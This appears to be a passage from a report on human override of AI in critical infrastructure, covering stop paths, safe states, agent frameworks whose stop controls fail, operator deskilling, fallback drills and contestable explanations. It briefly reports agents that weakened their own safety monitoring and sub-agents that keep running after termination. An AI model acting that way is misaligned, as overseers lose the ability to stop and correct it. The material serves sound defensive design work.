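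The steps take 12 minutes in total, so advice that arrives three or more minutes late leaves the operator too little time to check and replace it. The software could mark such advice as expired, and the operator could then go straight to a standard remedy. That would require only the last three steps, which take six minutes, so an operator who had waited five minutes could still relieve the line by minute 11.

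A utility should do this calculation using the times it would expect on a bad night, because the margin is small. If the simulator check takes eight minutes instead of four, the total is 16 minutes and the override fails. Waiting four minutes for a manager to answer the phone has the same effect.

The time operators take to notice a problem is often the hardest part of an override to estimate. FirstEnergy's operators went almost an hour and a half without realising that their alarms had frozen. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise particular caution where AI controls equipment directly, since a problem can grow before operators are aware of it. They recommend triggers that bring a person into the decision, such as a safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the state of the plant. Some faults develop too fast for a person to intervene and need automatic protection.

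### Safe states and smooth handovers

The decision takes less time if engineers have already defined the safe state that the process should move to when the AI system stops. A power grid or water supply must keep serving its customers, so its safe state must be one in which it keeps running. Engineers must therefore specify the acceptable flows, pressures or loads and the controller that will maintain them.

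CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that owners define a known good state and set the thresholds at which a plant returns to control without AI, for example if the AI system's outputs fall below a safety standard. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and the plant's safety and incident procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system. The agencies don't specify the thresholds, which have to differ between kinds of infrastructure, such as gas pipelines and railways.

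The handover can itself disturb the process. Suppose a PID controller, whose correction depends partly on how long an error has lasted, stands by for hours while an AI system holds a tank's level slightly below the controller's own set point. The controller keeps adding up the error, although it has no influence on the valve. If the operator then switches it in, it acts on the accumulated error and throws the valve open. Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, in which the standby controller tracks the valve's actual position so that it starts from there and moves gradually.

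Google's data-centre cooling system combines several such measures, according to Gamble and Gao. The AI program runs in the cloud and discards any action in which it has low confidence. It checks the remaining actions against limits the operators have set. The local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI system violates a safety constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and the software smooths the transfer to avoid sudden changes. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the site's conventional rules then take over. Human commands always override the AI system's.

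Google also confined the program to a narrower operating range, which gave up some of the possible savings. The system still cut cooling energy use by about 30% on average within months. This is Google's own account from 2018, and it includes no figures on how often operators left AI control or how well those handovers went. It does show that a large industrial user could build all these safeguards into a working system while saving a good deal of energy.

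### Queued and delegated tasks

A command may already be on its way when the operator presses stop. AI agents make this more likely because they break a job into steps and pass some of them to other programs. An agent at a waterworks might have scheduled a valve change, sent a work order to a contractor and sent a second agent an instruction to adjust a pump at another site. Closing the first agent's window would not cancel any of these.

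Software for building agents often handles interruptions badly. In *Stop Means Stop*, Sajjad Khan (2026) tested the stop controls of six widely used open-source frameworks against what a person would expect of them. While the agent waits for approval, no action that the controls are meant to hold back should take effect. A rejected action should never happen, and a resumed task should not repeat an action. Once the software has reported a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more should happen.

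None of the six frameworks met all these expectations. Five can pause for a person's approval before an action, but in all five the pause stopped only the branch of the task that needed approval. If the agent had started another action in parallel, it went ahead while the person was still deciding, and a rejection came too late to prevent it. Khan also found that some actions took effect after the software had reported a cancellation or a timeout, and that others ran twice when a task resumed. He used small test programs with no AI model, so the faults lie in the frameworks.

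Khan then connected real models to the frameworks, and in 215 of 1,200 runs an action ran during the pause. This happened in every run where the model had planned the two actions in parallel. In more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear, although malicious instructions hidden in the agent's input could trigger it. A utility could therefore use such an agent for months before an unusual plan exposed the problem. These frameworks mostly serve office software, where the actions are emails, payments and database changes, but in a plant the second action might open a breaker.

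Delegation can also let work continue after an override. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sub-agents that keep running unseen after someone terminates the agent that launched them. It recommends passing the interruption down to them and giving each agent narrower permissions than the one that delegated the task. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, gives more detailed steps. Once the parent agent loses its authority, the control software marks every delegation derived from it as invalid. The agents start no new work, cancel or contain what is in progress, and report any agent they cannot reach. The software withdraws outside credentials where it can and records which actions finished before the stop. If these steps take longer than a limit declared beforehand, people take over the incident.

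The choice between cancelling and containing matters in a physical plant because an operator who stops an agent halfway through a switching sequence may leave the grid in a worse state than if the sequence had finished or never started. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance, for each command, whether a stop should let it finish, reverse it or halt it where it is.

Withdrawing an agent's credentials also has limits. As *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out, it does not cover actions that another system has already accepted, or further tasks and triggers that came from them. Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent can keep acting once nobody renews them. But if a controller has already accepted a bad set point, the operator has to send it a better one.

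A stop can also halt agents that should keep running. Suppose a grid company's switching agent and its maintenance agent both use the same forecasting agent. An operator who stops the switching agent probably wants the forecasts for maintenance to continue. *VERA* (2026) gives an exact rule. It treats the system as a graph *G*, in which each link *e* represents one agent delegating work to another, and reach(*G*) is the set of agents that hold authority through some chain of links. Withdrawing link *e* should stop the agents that are in reach(*G*) but not in reach(*G* without *e*). A helper that served only the switching agent therefore stops, while the forecasting agent keeps running because it still has authority through the maintenance agent.

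This rule assumes that one valid chain of authority is enough, which is a common policy but not the only one. It also works better when an operator withdraws permission than when an operator suspects a fault. If the forecasting agent is producing the bad data, the operator needs to stop it for everyone, including the maintenance agent.

Operators can test whether a stop command reaches everything by issuing one. *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes a drill for network operators in which an employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a pending message to a vendor, then withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the child tasks ended and the logs recorded all of this. Tsipursky is right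 not to accept a green light on the dashboard as proof, since Khan's tests found frameworks that reported a cancellation before the last action had taken effect.

### A stop path outside the AI system

A stop command is unreliable if the AI system has to carry it out. The system may have crashed, an attacker may control it, or it may misinterpret its instructions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two recent incidents at OpenAI in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the safety monitoring of their own work.

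The stop should therefore act on something that the AI system cannot change, such as its network connection or its permission to write to the controller. A simple test is to freeze the AI server on purpose and see whether the operator can still take control.

Khan built a software version of such a path, a separate program called SoundGate that every action must pass through before it takes effect. SoundGate holds actions while a person decides, discards rejected ones, removes duplicates and blocks anything that arrives after a cancellation. In his tests it blocked every violation he had measured, on all six frameworks, and added about a millisecond to each change. The guarantee holds only if commands can't bypass SoundGate, as they could if a vendor also had a remote connection straight to a controller.

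Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, took a similar approach to robots, placing permission checks, monitoring, recovery and human override in a layer outside the AI agent. In 1,000 randomised simulation trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, it reduced the share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%, and 90.7% of recovery attempts succeeded. Even an outside layer that enforces stops very reliably can miss the moment when one is needed, so the system still needs an operator who notices trouble.

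The safest connection carries no commands from the AI system to the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer that the plant send data out to the AI system without giving it standing access back in. The operator can then cut the link at any moment and lose only the system's advice. Closed-loop control cannot work this way because the AI system has to send settings back to the plant. The two agencies and their partners recommend limiting the use of AI for active control without a human in the loop.

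### The Right-to-Override as a full specification

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) combines many of these parts in one specification covering power cuts during shortages, heating in public buildings and traffic signals. Its main purpose is to let city officials and residents' representatives pause automated systems that treat some groups badly, but it begins with the operator's power to stop those systems.

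| Level | Who may act | Grounds | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator stop | Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
| 2. Municipal pause | Designated municipal controller | Measures of fairness, accessibility or service cross a threshold | 72 hours |
| 3. Civic board hold | Standing board with community members | Serious, persistent or systemic effects | 30 days |

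The engineer on shift has written permission to act at the first level before the evidence is complete, as long as immediate harm is plausible. The engineer must log the stop, and a review follows.

Four monitors help determine when to intervene. The first is a disparity ratio, which compares the harm to a designated group with the harm to everyone else, each in proportion to a baseline such as electricity demand. If older residents lose 6% of the electricity they need and everyone else loses 5%, the ratio is 1.2, which is Mushkani's default threshold. The second monitor is the predicted rate of hazardous events, with a threshold of one in 10,000 hours, or roughly one every 14 months. The third measures how long a group has been without access to something, such as a lift, with a limit of 30 minutes in 24 hours. The fourth is a service-quality score, whose threshold depends on the service.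 Mushkani offers these values as illustrations, and the city staff and community organisations he consulted did not endorse any of them.

At each step, the software computes the AI system's next action and updates the monitors. If every monitor is within its bounds, the action goes ahead. If one crosses its threshold, the software selects a level, records the evidence, notifies the people concerned and applies the fallback for that level. It also starts a timer and a review.

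The specification allows only fallbacks that engineers have validated beforehand. In a power shortage, the utility rotates the cuts among its customers under a cap on disparity, spares the lines that serve clinics and lifts, and allocates generation by fixed rules without machine learning. An occupied building stays between 20 and 24 °C, with no night-time reduction while older or other protected users are present. Traffic signals return to fixed timings, with a walk phase in every cycle and no more than 60 seconds of red for pedestrians, and buses get priority on certain routes.

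Mushkani simulated one case of each kind.

| Case | What improved | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Load shedding | Energy that protected customers went without fell from 49.72 to 14.22 MWh, and the disparity ratio from 5.61 to 0.69 | The figure for general customers rose from 26.78 to 62.29 MWh |
| Heating | Two hours of discomfort for older visitors fell to none | 77 kWh of extra energy, about 1.1% |
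| Traffic signals | The median pedestrian wait fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, and buses deviated less from their schedule intervals (0.87 minutes on average instead of 1.59) | Mean vehicle delay rose by 6.0 seconds, from 48.2 to 54.2 |

All the data are synthetic, and much of the result is a direct consequence of the fallback rules. For instance, Mushkani proves that if the fallback keeps the disparity within the cap at every step, the disparity over the whole period also stays within the cap. This follows from adding up the steps, so a simulation could hardly have shown otherwise. Similarly, a rule that keeps an occupied building at 20 °C or more prevents cold evenings, and a 60-second limit on red lights shortens long waits.

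The efficiency losses are more informative in the heating and traffic cases, where no rule fixed them in advance. They look modest, though a real building or road network could give different figures. In the load-shedding case, Mushkani held the total shortage constant at 76.51 MWh, so the override could only move it from one group to the other. Protected customers were spared about 35.5 MWh, and general customers lost that much more. A ratio of 0.69 means that protected customers now lost less than their proportional share. A city may well want this for people who depend on medical equipment, but it is a choice about who should bear the shortage. Calling it a "limited efficiency loss", as the paper does, hides how much more electricity general customers lose.

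The simulations do not test human reaction times. In the load-shedding and traffic cases, the gate acts when a monitor crosses its threshold, so these cases test an automatic safeguard whose thresholds people have chosen. In the heating case, staff report that people are still in the building, but the simulation does not include the time they need to notice the cold and reach the controls. Whether a duty engineer could complete the five steps in time remains open, and that matters most at the first level, where the danger is immediate. A municipal controller or a civic board has far more time because the harm it deals with builds up over days.

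Mushkani's specification sets time limits but does not settle who decides that the algorithm may take over again. If an engineer stops it at two in the morning, the four hours end at six, perhaps before anyone who can diagnose the fault has arrived. A restart rule like the one for offshore work would be safer, because the process would stay on the fallback until a designated person had cleared the AI system. Staff would then need to be able to run the process without the AI system for as long as that takes, which may be much longer than four hours.

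## Can staff still run the system once the AI is off?

An override only helps if somebody can run the process afterwards. An operator who doubts the AI system but isn't sure the shift could cope without it has good reason to leave it on. That reason gets stronger as the plant comes to depend on the system.

How much skill staff need depends on the fallback. If float switches can keep a reservoir at a safe level, the operator mainly has to check that they are working. If a process can shut down cheaply and safely, nobody has to run it by hand. The chemical column at Yokkaichi is a harder case, because only manual control had worked there before the AI system took over more than four years ago. Unless the plant has arranged practice, an operator who joined in 2024 has had little chance to learn to run the column by hand.

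### The hardest work and the least practice

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation undermines its own fallback, the human operator. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. These are the hardest parts of the job, and automation has removed the routine work through which operators used to learn it.

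Manual skill fades first. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of watching a screen, the expert may control the process like a beginner again, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections. Operators also usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

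Operators' knowledge also fades, because people easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. If an overloaded line must be relieved within 15 minutes, getting a feel for the grid could take all 15. The automation may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it, so that the operator takes over late, when the process is already in a bad state.

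In 1983, former manual operators still supervised many automated plants, and Bainbridge reported concern that these plants relied on skills that later generations of operators would not have. The most successful automated systems might need the largest investment in training because operators rarely have to intervene. Bainbridge's paper concerns conventional automation and does not estimate how fast skills fade, but its reasoning applies at least as well to AI systems that take over planning and diagnosis.

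### Measurements of skill loss

Some of the most detailed recent measurements come from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 Polish doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which examine the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 their four clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after this change. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The drop (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

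Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the markings and concentrated less without them. But the clinics also took more patients from their waiting lists, using capacity freed when Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022. The two clinics with the highest rates at the start also had the largest drops, a pattern that chance alone can produce. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

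A further reason for doubt is that on the days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the AI arrived. In randomised trials, AI of this kind raised detection by about eight percentage points. So either the doctors had become less careful even with the AI running, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. If the patients differed, that would also explain part of the drop on the days without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies the Polish study as the only direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and treats it as an early signal.

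A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
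| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI than before it. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same. A modest loss is still possible, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of roughly five percentage points. An earlier study that followed doctors for three years also found no decline, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a letter about it, called the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may have improved for other reasons over that time.

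The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. That would help a plant that has months to readjust, but when an AI system fails at night, the staff were still relying on it that afternoon. The Polish study is thus the closer comparison for the first hours after an override.

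Longer use may erode skills further. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The article also reports an experiment by researchers at Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted engineers did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, the skill someone most needs when taking over from a faulty system. The experiment measured how much people learned, so it applies more to new operators than to veterans.

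Findings about doctors, accountants and programmers apply only imperfectly to plant operators. The Polish doctors still practiced regularly without AI, while an operator who supervises closed-loop control may go months without doing so and could lose more skill. But operators can see within minutes how a tank or a column responds to their actions, which should help them relearn. The evidence is too thin to predict how much skill operators in a given control room will lose, so a utility that wants to know will have to measure it.

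### When the skill leaves the industry

A utility that has lost its own skills can hire people who still have them only if such people exist, and Price (2026) warns in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* that they may not. Nobody knows which jobs AI will replace or when, but students avoid a career and employers stop training for it as soon as they believe it is ending. His example is COBOL, an old programming language that many US government systems still need and few courses teach. In 2020, when 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running. Price wants governments to use training and what amounts to a reserve force to preserve human capabilities in critical sectors, even where AI has improved the work.

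Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make a similar argument about whole infrastructures in *Load-Bearing*, a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment in December. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which will deepen dependence on it and leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. They recommend that governments and companies adopt resilience measures now, before reversal becomes impractical or prohibitively expensive. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since, and Pendleton and colleagues see the same pattern beginning with AI, with higher stakes.

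This kind of dependence can grow without anyone choosing it. A utility saves a salary by not replacing a retiring operator, and the remaining staff manage because the AI system does part of the work. After several retirements, the utility can no longer switch the AI system off.

### What a tested fallback contains

One proposal from the AI safety community would make plants test the claim "we would switch to manual", which is easy to write in a risk register. Staff would have to show that they can run core operations for 72 hours without AI, under stress and within agreed limits. The proposal is written with chemical plants in mind, but its five elements suit other infrastructure. The table applies them to the waterworks whose level sensor sticks. Its figures are invented except for the 30 minutes, which is the proposal's own example.

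| Element | Possible entry in the waterworks' plan |
|---|---|
| Triggers | Two level sensors disagree by more than 10 cm, pump commands swing back and forth, the level nears the overflow alarm, or the operator thinks something is wrong |
| Who may invoke it | The operator on shift, without calling anyone first |
| Target time | A steady level within limits, without AI, in 30 minutes |
| What disappears | The demand forecast, the pump schedule, the AI's sorting of alarms, and the flow forecast used for chlorine dosing |
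| Conditions for return | Engineers have found the cause and checked the data and model, and the system has run for a time as an adviser only |

The triggers for switching the AI off should include the operator's suspicion, because measurable triggers cover only the faults that somebody foresaw. Under the proposal, the shift supervisor decides how long the AI system stays off. Security staff investigate and contain the problem but cannot veto urgent safety decisions.

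A target of 30 minutes is useful only if the process can wait that long. The overloaded line allows only 15 minutes, so something else, such as a standard remedy prepared in advance, has to keep the situation under control while the operator takes over.

It is easy to neglect listing what operators lose when the AI is off. They normally keep their control-system screens, wired alarms and written procedures. But if the AI had been sorting the alarms, they suddenly see many more of them, without a summary of which ones matter. Bainbridge saw a related problem with computer displays, and favoured an earlier suggestion to show the main readings on displays wired directly to the instruments. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* warns that apparently separate systems may rely on the same model or cloud service, so a second AI system kept as a fallback can fail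 along with the first.

The proposal illustrates this with a tabletop exercise. An AI system has optimised a distillation column for three years when its recommendations become aggressive and the column starts to oscillate. The staff switch off the AI and expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes, but they need considerably longer because they must work out safe settings and coordinate with neighbouring units. One junior operator has only seen operation without the optimiser covered in training slides. The exercise is hypothetical and uses no real plant data, so it shows what to look for in a drill but is not evidence of how long a real crew would take.

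Seventy-two hours is a sensible starting point for a test with the AI off, because it spans several shifts and so tests more than the best crew. The right length depends on how long the AI system would stay off in a real failure. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends separate recovery targets for the service and for trust in its outputs. If a vendor can restart a failed model in an hour but engineers need five days to find out why it gave bad advice, the plant needs staff who can run it without the AI for five days.

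Managers should also decide before an incident what conditions must be met to switch the AI back on, because the pressure to do so grows as the costs of keeping it off mount. When the AI is switched back on, it should at first only advise, while staff keep running the process and compare its advice with their own decisions. This tests the repaired AI and gives staff some of the practice they had been missing.

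### Live drills and simulators

Operators lose the AI system's benefits during an AI-off drill. At Yokkaichi, the AI system held the column's level with 40% less steam than manual control, so operators working by hand would use about two-thirds more. An eight-hour drill every month would take up about 1.1% of the year and raise annual steam use for this task by about 0.7%. Other drills could cost far more. Santee Cooper estimates that its AI forecasting saves up to $100,000 an hour, so a 72-hour drill there could cost up to $7.2 million. Forecasters can practise at lower cost by making their own forecasts before they see the AI system's and acting only on whichever has been better tested.

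The larger worry is safety, because a live drill puts people whose skills are in doubt in control of a real process, where a mistake can do real harm, such as making a tank overflow. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, and using simulators wherever that idea is "laughable". A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Simulators also let staff rehearse emergencies that nobody would deliberately cause in a real system.

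No simulator can reproduce a fault that its designers don't know about, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses. If an AI system learned on a simulator of the plant, as the one at Yokkaichi did, staff who practise on the same simulator may pick up the same mistakes about how the plant behaves. A live drill can expose those mistakes and practical problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as a night crew that is one person short.

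Simulators are better for practising fast or dangerous failures, while live drills suit slow processes in calm conditions. A cautious utility would start by turning the AI off on one unit for one hour, with all independent protection armed, and extend the drill only if the results allow it. If even this seems too risky on a quiet day, the operators can hardly rely on their override in a storm. The utility would record how long the crew took to reach stable control, what errors they made and how many of the staff have taken part.

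The utility should tell staff when they are in a drill. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often, and staff who suspect that every odd reading is an exercise may respond badly to a real fault. Staff may well welcome the practice. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

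## What makes an explanation contestable during operations?

To judge whether an AI system's advice is wrong, operators need something in the advice that they can check. Knowing that wind output influenced a recommendation, or that the system is 92% confident in it, may not help them find a mistake. Drills prepare operators to run a process without the system, but they don't help them judge its advice.

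### From appeals to control rooms

The idea of contestable AI comes largely from debates about data protection law. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, Almada (2019) finds that the legal right to have a person intervene in an automated decision is hard to use. People often lack the information they need, and the person who intervenes can introduce new biases. Almada therefore wants designers to provide for contesting at every stage of a system's life, an approach called "contestability by design".

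An explanation alone doesn't make a system's decisions contestable. Schmude et al. (2025) separate explainability, which helps people understand a system, from contestability, which lets them challenge what it decides. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller et al., 2023) reports a related distinction by Henin and Le Métayer, in which an explanation describes how a system reached its output, while a justification gives reasons why the output is acceptable by a standard outside the system. Anyone who contests a decision claims that it falls short of such a standard, so they need a justification as well as an explanation.

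Contesting a decision also requires a procedure. In Amsterdam, cars with cameras read number plates and check whether drivers have paid for parking. "No payment for this plate" explains a fine, but does not justify it if the driver had stopped to unload. An inspector therefore looks at four photographs before the city issues the fine, and the owner has six weeks to object through a website that shows the pictures. Without the inspector and the website, an owner might have to pay an unjustified fine even if they understood the reason given for it.

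The distinction between explanation and justification also applies to grid operation. "The software chose this plan because it needs the fewest switching actions" is an explanation, and may well be true. "Under this plan, no line exceeds its limit if any one other line fails" is a justification, because it refers to a security rule that applies whatever the software does. An operator who knows that a line is under repair can use that knowledge to challenge only the second statement.

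*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats contestability as the ability to change a past decision. An older definition from Hirsch and colleagues, quoted by Alfrink and colleagues, suits control rooms better. It describes contestability as "humans challenging machine predictions", so that the person in charge can step in before a decision takes effect.

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi et al., 2024) comes closest to a specification of contestability. It requires that the system be able to explain itself and correct any faults that a successful challenge exposes. The challenger must have grounds for the challenge, and the system and challenger must be able to interact. A challenge can concern one output, the reasoning that led to it, or the whole model. During a shift, an operator has time for the first two at most, so engineers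 should assess the whole model at another time.

### Five tests

For a control room, these requirements become five tests. An explanation is contestable during operations if:

1. it states the premises of the recommendation;
2. the operator can check each premise against a source independent of the AI system;
3. the checks fit within the time budget;
4. correcting a premise changes the recommendation whenever the correction matters;
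5. the utility records the dispute and somebody answers it.

The premises are the facts and assumptions that must be true for the recommendation to hold, such as a wind forecast or the availability of a pump. They need not include the model's internal logic, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* does not require it either. Omissions from a calculation are also premises, and they are easy to overlook. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for planning changes to a grid's connections a day ahead. The method treats uncertain forecasts as fixed numbers, and its "no overload" result covers only the heating of lines in a simplified model, so the voltage could still be wrong. An operator who takes "no overload" to mean "safe" is relying on a premise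 that the method does not check.

Checking an AI system's premise independently is harder than it looks. At the waterworks with the stuck level sensor, an operator who checks the ordinary control screen will see the same low reading the AI system used, because the screen and the system take it from the same sensor. The check would seem to confirm the mistake, but a float switch or a look at the reservoir would reveal it.

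Time limits how many premises an operator can check. In the earlier example of the overloaded line, everything except checking takes 8 of the 15 minutes. At one minute each, the operator can check seven premises in the remaining time, or two if the advice comes five minutes late. A complete list of forty premises would therefore fail the third test. The software should start with the premises closest to overturning the recommendation.

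The fourth test distinguishes contesting an explanation from commenting on it. An operator who types "pump 3 is out of service" into a notes field has only commented if the schedule still uses pump 3. The test includes the words "whenever the correction matters" because a system that dropped its advice at every objection would be no more useful than one that never did.

An operator's refusal must take effect at once, even though recording and answering the dispute can take days. The answer can still help later shifts. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) presented proposed grid configurations to operators and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They then turned the objections into constraints for the optimisation software, so an operator who had to reject the same impractical plan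 every week could stop it from appearing.

### A wind forecast that is wrong

An invented example shows what the tests demand. An AI system recommends a switching plan for the coming hour. The grid has to survive the loss of any one line, so the plan must leave enough room on the others. For the line with the least room, engineers have worked out, in megawatts:

*flow after the fault = 640 + 0.5 × wind output*

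The line carries 640 MW from the rest of the grid plus half the output of a nearby wind farm, and its limit is 1,000 MW. The AI system uses the forecast of 600 MW of wind, calculates a flow of 640 + 300 = 940 MW, and classifies the plan as safe. But the operator sees 780 MW of wind on a meter that the AI system does not use. With that figure, the flow would be 640 + 390 = 1,030 MW, which is 30 MW over the limit.

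How quickly the operator finds this out depends on what the screen shows. The flow reaches 1,000 MW when the wind output reaches (1,000 − 640) ÷ 0.5 = 720 MW. If the plan carries the note "valid while wind stays below 720 MW", the operator can compare 780 with 720 and object within seconds, without doing the calculation or knowing how the software found the plan. The note also shows how strong the objection is, because the plan would be safe only if the meter were reading more than 60 MW too high, an error of about 8%.

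Now suppose the screen shows only "92% confident". The figure might be correct. If errors in the wind forecast follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 85 MW, then 720 MW is 1.41 standard deviations above the forecast, and the wind will stay below it about 92% of the time. This time the operator's meter shows 780 MW. Yet no meter reading can contradict "92% confident", and the operator can't tell whether the system has already taken the 780 MW into account. To refute the figure, someone would have to collect many such plans and count how many turned out to be safe, which an engineer could reasonably do over several months but an operator can't do in the next ten minutes.

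An explanation can include a probability and still be contestable. Operators can contest "There is a 92% chance that wind stays below 720 MW" because it names the quantity and the limit.

The operator then enters 780 MW. The system should withdraw the plan or add a remedy, such as reducing the wind farm's output. A 60 MW reduction would bring the flow back to 1,000 MW, and a somewhat larger one would leave a margin. If the meter had shown 700 MW, the flow would have been 990 MW and the system should have kept the plan. A buyer can enter both values to test whether the system responds correctly to corrections.

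### Six forms of explanation

The main forms of explanation perform very differently on the five tests. Results on the last two depend heavily on the software around the explanation, so the table describes each form as designers would normally build it.

| Form | Premises stated? | Independent check? | Quick enough? | Correction changes advice? | Dispute recorded and answered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
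| Feature-importance scores | Names them, without limits | Hardly | Quick to read | No | No |
| Counterfactuals | Usually one at a time | Yes, if measurable | Yes | Only if the system recalculates | No |
| Confidence figures | No | Only over many cases | Quick to read | No | No |
| Ranked alternatives with evidence | Partly | Yes, with a separate simulator | If the list is short | Only if the system recalculates | Not by itself |
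| Formal argumentation | Yes | Yes, if measurable | Depends on the display | Yes | Recorded; a person must answer |
| Language-model narrative with a physics solver | If the software lists the solver's inputs | Yes for the inputs, no for the narrative | Depends on the solver | Yes, if the solver runs again | Recorded, if the software logs each run |

Feature-importance scores divide a model's output among its inputs. If the wind farm produces 400 MW on average, the usual flow after the fault is 840 MW, and a typical method would credit the wind with the extra 100 MW in the prediction of 940 MW. This has some use because it directs the operator's attention to the wind. But the score "wind: +100" includes neither the 600 MW of wind that the system assumed nor the 720 MW at which the plan fails.

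Leofante and colleagues make the same point with a loan example. A rule denies credit to anyone without continuous employment and counts every career break as an interruption. An applicant who took parental leave would learn from a feature-importance score only that the career break mattered. They have a much better case once they see the rule itself, because they can object to how it treats parental leave.

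A counterfactual describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. One example is "The system would have rejected this plan at 720 MW of wind," which includes the same limit as the note that worked so well. In most of the literature, however, counterfactuals have a different purpose. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from recourse, in which people accept the decision as correct and ask what they could change to get a better one. A counterfactual that shows loan applicants how much more they would have to earn serves recourse. Leofante and colleagues object that such methods don't account for the possibility that the decision was wrong, perhaps because of bad data, and allow no follow-up questions.

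Operators can use a counterfactual for either purpose, but one that varies a single premise can mislead them. Suppose the wind is at 700 MW and the flow from the rest of the grid is 660 MW instead of 640. Neither change alone would overload the line, since the totals would be 990 and 960 MW. Together they give 660 + 350 = 1,010 MW and overload it, although the wind is still below 720 MW. The note should therefore include the other premise: "valid while wind stays below 720 MW, if the rest of the grid contributes no more than 640 MW".

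Ranked alternatives give the operator several options to weigh, with the evidence for and against each, instead of a single one to accept or reject. Miller proposed this approach in 2023 and calls it evaluative AI. Suppose the screen also shows a second plan, which needs two more switching actions but puts only 590 MW plus half the wind output on the line. At 780 MW of wind, the flow would be 980 MW. An operator who has just found the fault in the first plan then doesn't have to think of a replacement before time runs out.

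Operators will find it harder to contest the omission of a plan than a plan they can see. Groeneveld and colleagues compared two ways of generating plans, using data from a highly congested day on the Dutch grid. An evolutionary search, which improves a population of candidate plans step by step, missed some plans that would have removed every overload in the model with little switching. An exact method found them. After preparatory calculations, it took less than three minutes to find every plan that no other plan beats on all counts, within set limits on switching and complexity. Operators who saw only the results of the evolutionary search might have accepted more switching than they needed to, with no sign on their screens that plans with less switching existed.

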